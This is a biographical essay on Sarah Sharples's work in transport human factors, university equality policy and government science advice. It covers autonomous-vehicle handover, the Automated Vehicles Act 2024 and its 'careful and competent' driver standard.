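The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee published its report, *Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, on 15 March 2017. According to the UK Parliament's summary, *Government needs to take action to ensure UK benefits from autonomous vehicles*, the committee told the government to prioritise research on behaviour and make it an integral part of any trials it funded. This was the main thing Sharples had asked for. The summary does not mention driving tests or people without smartphones.

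Several other witnesses made the same point as Sharples, so it is hard to say how much of this was due to her. The press coverage of handover drew on another witness, Neville Stanton of the University of Southampton. The BBC's *Tech ‘could make drivers complacent’* (2017) quoted Stanton, who had told the committee that even the most observant driver's mind would wander. It also reported research in which drivers of automated cars took six times longer to respond when another vehicle braked in an emergency.

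In her oral evidence, Sharples had asked how to make handover work. The committee went further, warning that the risk might be "too great to tolerate". When the Lords debated the report in December 2017, the committee's chairman, the Earl of Selborne, suggested that it might be wiser to eliminate level 3 (Hansard, 2017). Some manufacturers were already considering this, and Ford's chief engineer for autonomous vehicles had said that the company might go straight to level 4 (Brown, *U.K. Lawmakers*).

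Selborne also said that only level 5 would eradicate, or nearly eradicate, human error. Sharples had asked parliamentarians two years earlier to put less weight on human error, and her hospital examples suggest why. People also design, buy and maintain the equipment, and removing the driver does not prevent their mistakes.

### The equality post

In June 2018 the University of Nottingham (2018) advertised a full-time, three-year post to its own academics as Pro-Vice-Chancellor for Equality, Diversity and Inclusion. Sharples started on 1 September, with a seat on the executive board. The university wanted her to tackle problems such as the gender pay gap among staff and the attainment gap for black and minority ethnic students. Her title later included "and People".

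She was the first full-time holder of such a post in UK academia, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Professor Sarah Sharples FREng*. "Full-time" matters because a university can also give the work to someone who has another job, as Nottingham did for a few months after she left, when its head of global engagement covered the post.

In October 2018, a few weeks after Sharples started her term, the University of Nottingham won a silver Athena SWAN award for gender equality. It was the first success announced in her term, and in a message to the university she credited it to colleagues led by Marion Walker. She also said that good work had become "lost" because nobody had been responsible for all of it, and promised a single plan for staff and students.

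The University of Nottingham then signed up to Working Forward, a national campaign to support pregnant women and new parents at work, and produced a guide to equality for students' personal tutors, according to its news items. It also published a review of its support for disabled staff. In February 2021 it applied for a bronze award under the Race Equality Charter, a scheme for universities, with a three-year action plan, though Sharples (2021) wrote in *Reflecting on Diversity Festival and looking ahead to International Day* that "the real work starts here".

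The pledges, guides, reviews and application don't show whether either gap narrowed. Three years is also a short time to change who gets promoted or how students do in their degrees. Sharples left the post in the summer of 2021, a few months into the race equality plan, so carrying it out fell mostly to her successor, Katherine Linehan, who was due to start the following January.

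## Chief scientific adviser at the Department for Transport, and honours since

Sharples's appointment as chief scientific adviser (CSA) to the Department for Transport was announced in March 2021, while she still held her equality post at Nottingham. Horizon, a Nottingham research institute she worked with, said in its notice *Professor Sarah Sharples to become Transport Chief Scientific Adviser* that she would start in July and advise ministers and civil servants on all policy involving science and technology. The university seconded her, so she remained a professor there.

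She succeeded Phil Blythe, Professor of Intelligent Transport Systems at Newcastle, who had been chief scientific adviser since 2015. Newcastle University (2018) announced his second term, of three years, in September 2018. Both signed the foreword to the Department for Transport's *Science Plan* (2021), published in August, about a month after she started.

### What the job involves

A chief scientific adviser (CSA) is the senior scientist in a government department and provides evidence and independent challenge, but ministers make the decisions. Under the 2021 plan, the transport CSA reports regularly to ministers, sits on the department's senior boards and reports once a year to its executive committee and main board. The CSA also heads the department's scientists and engineers, according to the official role description, *DfT Chief Scientific Adviser*. CSAs across government form a network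 under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, who was Sir Patrick Vallance when Sharples started and Dame Angela McLean when she left.

Policy teams, rather than the chief scientific adviser, develop most of the Department for Transport's research programmes, and a research and development board oversees them. Sharples chaired that board, according to the department's statement on research integrity for the year to March 2023.

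Suppose a roads team wants to pay for a trial of hydrogen lorries. The CSA might ask whether anyone has already run one, whether the trial is big enough to give a clear answer and who will use the results. If a minister later wants to base a decision on the trial, the CSA can advise on how far to rely on its results.

Sharples described the job in *UK Transport Research and Innovation*, an article she wrote for the Eno Center for Transportation, an American think tank, after visiting the United States in January 2023. She oversaw the research programme, gave it "friendly challenge" and used the results to give ministers assurance. She also spent much of her time visiting companies and universities, because the department could do only a small part of the research it needed.

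The chief scientific adviser is meant to be independent, which makes "friendly" an odd word for the role. The 2021 plan also expected the adviser to persuade outside researchers to support the department's priorities, so the same person promoted the research programme and checked it. Having a university post to go back to probably made it easier for Sharples to be blunt. But most of this advice is private, so outsiders can't tell how often she changed a decision.

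### Research questions and money

The Department for Transport tells outside researchers what it wants to know through *DfT areas of research interest*, a public list of questions for universities and companies to work on. In 2021 the department promised a contact person for every question, and in 2023 Sharples wrote that a new set of strategic questions would go into that year's edition. The subjects are broad. In the foreword to the 2021 plan, a minister mentioned how to make transport greener, keep it safe and secure, and give all communities an equal opportunity to succeed.

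The department also pays for research and trials directly. In her 2023 article, Sharples gave examples at different stages of development:

- **Early ideas:** Transport Research and Innovation Grants go to small teams, often start-ups. Projects included technology to help disabled people use transport and ways to reduce the torque a ship needs, which saves fuel.
- **Shared research:** The department had invited bids for two research hubs, one on clean shipping and one on resilient, net zero transport. A three-year programme called Live Labs 2 supported new ideas for local roads.
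- **Large trials:** The Clean Maritime Demonstration Competition was worth £60 million and the Zero Emission Road Freight Demonstrator, for lorries, £200 million.

These were the department's programmes, and the sums don't measure her personal influence. In her introduction to the *DfT Science, Innovation and Technology Plan 2025* (2025), she counts the shipping and lorry programmes among the successes since 2021. She also mentions a new team to follow emerging technologies such as AI, and the department's move to managing its research as a single portfolio.

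A railway bridge near Cardiff shows what the department hopes to get from such work. Engineers needed to run an electric line under the bridge, but the design standard required a gap of 270 millimetres between the two. Network Rail and its partners used insulating paint and surge arrestors to reduce the gap to as little as 20 millimetres. According to the 2025 plan, the research and first installation cost £2 million and avoided about £40 million of rebuilding. That installation was in 2019, two years before Sharples arrived. Clean ships and lorries will take longer to judge, because a trial can succeed without anyone buying them afterwards.

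### Speaking about automation

Decarbonisation took up much of the job, but self-driving vehicles were closer to her own research. In 2016 she had told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that the handover of control between vehicle and driver needed more study. The department she now advised had to decide what legal requirements to set for cars with no human driver.

Early in her term, Sharples wrote a short article for the aviation safety magazine *HindSight*. *Fallibility and brilliance* argued that digital technology often changes a person's job rather than replacing the person. Her best example was the manufacture of mirrored metal products. Machines do most of the work, but polishing depends on touch and is still best left to an expert. The polisher ends up alone among machines, and the factory may struggle to pass on the skill. In cancer screening, software that speeds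 up the reading of scans raises questions about who is accountable for the decision and how staff stay familiar with reading scans.

She also wrote that signallers often override automatic route setting to improve performance and because they like to stay involved. This fits the interviews and observations in the Nottingham rail research, where distrust was only one of several reasons signallers intervened.

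In the article, Sharples favoured "living laboratories", where researchers test technology in real places. She thought it was very hard, if not impossible, to reproduce in a laboratory or simulator all the ways that different people use a technology. She had asked the Lords for both simulator studies and full-scale trials, but in the article she put more weight on the trials.

On 27 September 2022 she gave a Turing Lecture, *Where next for self-driving vehicles?*, at the Royal Institution in London. Over 140 people attended and another 530 watched online, according to the University of Edinburgh's *The Turing Lectures* (2022). The Royal Institution had advertised a talk on the technology behind driverless cars and the measures needed for safety and accountability, as British trials began that year.

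Her subject was the relationship between science and policy. Transport had used automation for years but was now moving towards autonomy, and she asked how research could inform policy and legislation quickly enough to keep up. She also asked how to make sure self-driving vehicles benefited individuals, society and the economy. A car that drove well could still fall short, for example if it added to congestion or if disabled people couldn't use it. She answered more of the audience's questions in The Alan Turing Institute's podcast *Where next for self-driving vehicles?* (2023).

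The following May she spoke to the Smeatonian Society, a group of engineers, and returned to Bainbridge's point that automation leaves people to check the machines and do the leftover tasks. Her example was car maintenance, which many owners could once do themselves but which now often needs a specialist.

She also told the engineers that "we cannot automate by stealth" and that the public would have to see that automation worked really well, according to the Smeatonian Society (2023). One of the society's discussion groups said people won't accept that self-driving vehicles are better than humans if the vehicles cause accidents that a human would have prevented. A self-driving fleet could halve the number of deaths and still face this objection, because some of the people it killed would have survived with human drivers.

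That September she gave the Cleevely Lecture for the Centre for Science and Policy in Cambridge. As Choi reported in *Future of Transport* (2023), she warned that people often lose their understanding of machines through automation, as the machines become less intuitive and harder to picture. She thought technology could make transport safer but never completely safe.

### The Thomas Hawksley Lecture

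Sharples made her fullest public argument about automation on 11 December 2024, when she gave the Thomas Hawksley Lecture, "Humans and Automation – Safety by Design", at the Institution of Mechanical Engineers in London. Carolyn Griffiths, who founded the Rail Accident Investigation Branch, organised the lecture. Flaig reported in *Automation for a safer world* that Sharples began with two air accidents.

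In 1989, one of an airliner's engines failed and the pilots shut down the other by mistake. The aircraft crashed at Kegworth while attempting an emergency landing at East Midlands Airport, and 47 people died. Investigators found many reasons for the mistake, including the cockpit's design, the number of alarms and interruptions, and the pilots' mental models of how the aircraft worked. In 2009, Chesley Sullenberger and Jeffrey Skiles landed an Airbus on the Hudson River in New York after a bird strike, and all 155 people on board survived.

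Sharples pointed out that both crews were experienced, took their responsibility seriously and believed they were doing the right thing. An engineer learns more by asking why the wrong engine looked like the right one than by calling one crew careless and the other heroic, which is easy to do once the outcome is known.

The accidents illustrate well how people make decisions under pressure, but they are weak evidence about modern automation. Sharples chose them for their opposite outcomes, and both emergencies began with engine damage rather than a fault in an automated system. The rest of her argument relies more on the kind of research Bainbridge had used.

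Automation now does some of the thinking as well as the physical work, so designers can no longer divide a job neatly between person and machine. She said the hardest cases are those where the two work together and the person is still accountable, as with current driving technologies. Organisations buy a system because it is faster or more accurate than a person, then make a person responsible for what it produces.

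If a self-steering car brakes for no apparent reason, the driver supervising it has to work out within a second or two whether it has detected something they missed. The more reliable the car is, the less practice the driver gets at making that judgement. Sharples warned that when people are replaced, they can lose both their skills and their understanding of the whole system.

Testing before release can't remove the problem. She said AI is only as good as the data behind it, and some technologies have worked less well for people of certain ethnicities. Self-driving vehicles also encounter "edge cases", rare situations their designers did not predict.

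She suggested that companies employ human factors specialists alongside their engineers, which had made an enormous difference in some places. But she admitted that there would never be enough specialists for every company, so other engineers needed methods they could use themselves. She also wanted specialists on the committees that write technical standards, and guidance to help safety assessors recognise when to call one in.

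Her other main proposal was to monitor systems once they are in use and share the findings. Monitoring is needed to notice edge cases when they occur, since nobody can predict them all. Aviation, shipping, rail and road operators can already collect information on how pilots and drivers perform.

She called the goal "responsible automation", meaning automation that makes systems, people and the world safer. This definition is rather loose, since it describes the result but gives no way to tell beforehand whether a design is responsible. She also asked how to make sure that a person can take responsibility for some parts of a task and the technology for others, but left that question largely open.

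Griffiths thought the subject needed more work too. She later said engineers were overdue a systematic framework for dealing with human performance in automated systems, according to IMechE, which hosted the lecture.

Margaret Winchcomb, deputy executive director of the transport safety charity PACTS, spoke more cautiously at the same event. She said that vehicles were not yet reliably fully autonomous and could not manage every situation, so "we should not let them run before they can walk". PACTS (2022) had taken a similar position, telling a parliamentary inquiry that it supported research into self-driving vehicles but would oppose any shortcuts on safety.

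Winchcomb was right that no vehicle could cope with everything, but some could already drive themselves in limited areas. By January 2025 the American company Waymo had covered 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo's own peer-reviewed research found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers. This is strong evidence of safety for Waymo's cars on the American roads where they drove, but weaker evidence for another company's cars in London, where the streets are different.

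### The law and its "careful and competent" driver

The Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024, according to *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, a briefing by the law firm CMS. To qualify as self-driving under the Act, a vehicle must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally. The Transport Secretary must judge this using a statement of safety principles, which must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and for safer roads overall. That standard is higher than the average driver's, since the average includes tired, distracted and drunk drivers. The department consulted on ten draft principles from 17 June to 9 September 2026. They include obeying the Highway Code, anticipating hazards and driving autonomously only within the vehicle's design limits. The department does not appear to have published a final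 version by early December 2026.

The industry body ITS UK, in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), called the draft a strong and sensible foundation. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reported on six workshops with members of the public in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Many participants found the phrase "careful and competent driver" ambiguous, although they accepted the standard more readily once they understood that it meant better than average. They often assumed that such a driver would have avoided every accident the researchers described. They also distrusted information from manufacturers and wanted independent checks that continued after the cars were on the road.

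The department decided against suggestions of a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because early British fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results for some time. The motorway figures that Andy Graham gave the Lords alongside Sharples in 2016 show how many miles such results can require.

Instead, the draft principles describe how a good driver behaves. The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such a driver. This is plausible, but a machine might handle every ordinary hazard well and still fail in a way no human would. The department accepts that self-driving vehicles may bring different risks, and the Act requires it to monitor the vehicles and report every year.

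Sharples called for similar monitoring in the Hawksley Lecture, but that was seven months after the Act, so the lecture can't have been the source of the requirement.

The draft does not cover the safety of handover, the subject she had discussed most with the Lords. The department intends to deal with that in other rules. Cars that need constant supervision fall outside the self-driving test, so the principles don't solve the problem of drivers who are accountable for a machine they can't easily check.

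Driverless passenger services were running in several American and Chinese cities by October 2026 but had not launched in Europe, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). Companies were testing cars in London and hoped to start carrying passengers before the end of the year. The government issues the permits, but Transport for London must consent. The committee was unconvinced by safety claims from American cities, and Jeff Tumlin, who was San Francisco's director of transportation when the cars arrived there, also questioned them. The vehicles on trial in London were not wheelchair accessible and would have no driver to help disabled or older passengers get in.

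### Her part in the legislation

Sharples was chief scientific adviser while the government settled its policy on self-driving vehicles and Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Royal Academy of Engineering lists automation and safety across different kinds of transport among the subjects she led on, and she gave her views on them in lectures.

In Challen's *Honorary CIHT Fellow talks of CBE pride* (2026), Sharples mentioned advising the department "as it progressed the legislation and guidance" on vehicle automation. There is no good reason to doubt this, since giving such advice was her job, but she did not say what she advised or which parts of the law her advice affected.

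She did not claim to have set the "careful and competent" standard, and the department's account of its origins doesn't mention her. The Law Commissions, the public bodies that review the law in England and Wales and in Scotland, spent four years on the subject. They considered three possible standards:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
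- safer overall than the average human driver

Opinions were divided, so in January 2022 the Law Commissions recommended leaving the choice to the Transport Secretary. The government proposed "competent and careful" in a policy paper later that year. Of those who responded, 56% supported it and 39% opposed it. Sharples had been in post for about six months when the Law Commissions reported. She may well have advised on the government's choice, but the wording was already under consideration.

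### Manchester and honours

The University of Manchester announced in June 2025 that Sharples would become Vice-President and Dean of Science and Engineering, with a seat on the university's executive. Peter Green ran the faculty until she arrived in September. Her term as chief scientific adviser ended in October 2025, according to the university's *Prof Sarah Sharples appointed to the Council for Science and Technology* (2026), so the two jobs may have overlapped briefly.

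Her successor is Patricia Thornley, a specialist in sustainable energy from Aston University. The Department for Transport appointed Thornley on 2 December 2025, to start early in 2026, according to its *Professor Patricia Thornley appointed as new DfT Chief Scientific Adviser*. She was already deputy chair of the department's Scientific Advisory Council. Her background suits the work on fuels and emissions, but the department no longer has a human factors specialist as its chief scientific adviser while it works out the rules on handover. It still employs social and behavioural scientists in its policy teams.

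Sharples received three honours between 2024 and 2026:

- **2024:** Fellow of the Royal Academy of Engineering. The citation calls her an international expert in applying human factors to transport, manufacturing and healthcare, and describes her influence on transport research funding as "significant".
- **June 2025:** Honorary Fellow of the Chartered Institution of Highways and Transportation, the professional body for people who plan, build and run transport networks.
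- **New Year Honours 2026:** Commander of the Order of the British Empire (CBE). The award recognises her work in transport, in research on manufacturing and on equality, diversity and inclusion, according to the University of Manchester's *Four Professors from our University recognised in King’s New Year Honours* (2026).

She said she was "quite overwhelmed" by the CBE, and thanked people from under-represented and disadvantaged groups who had guided her equality work. She described it to Challen as recognition for putting people at the centre of transport design. She said there was no room for complacency, because women were still under-represented in senior engineering and science posts.

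In April 2026 she joined the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. Angela McLean, its co-chair, cited her expertise in social and behavioural science and her experience of using scientific advice in government.
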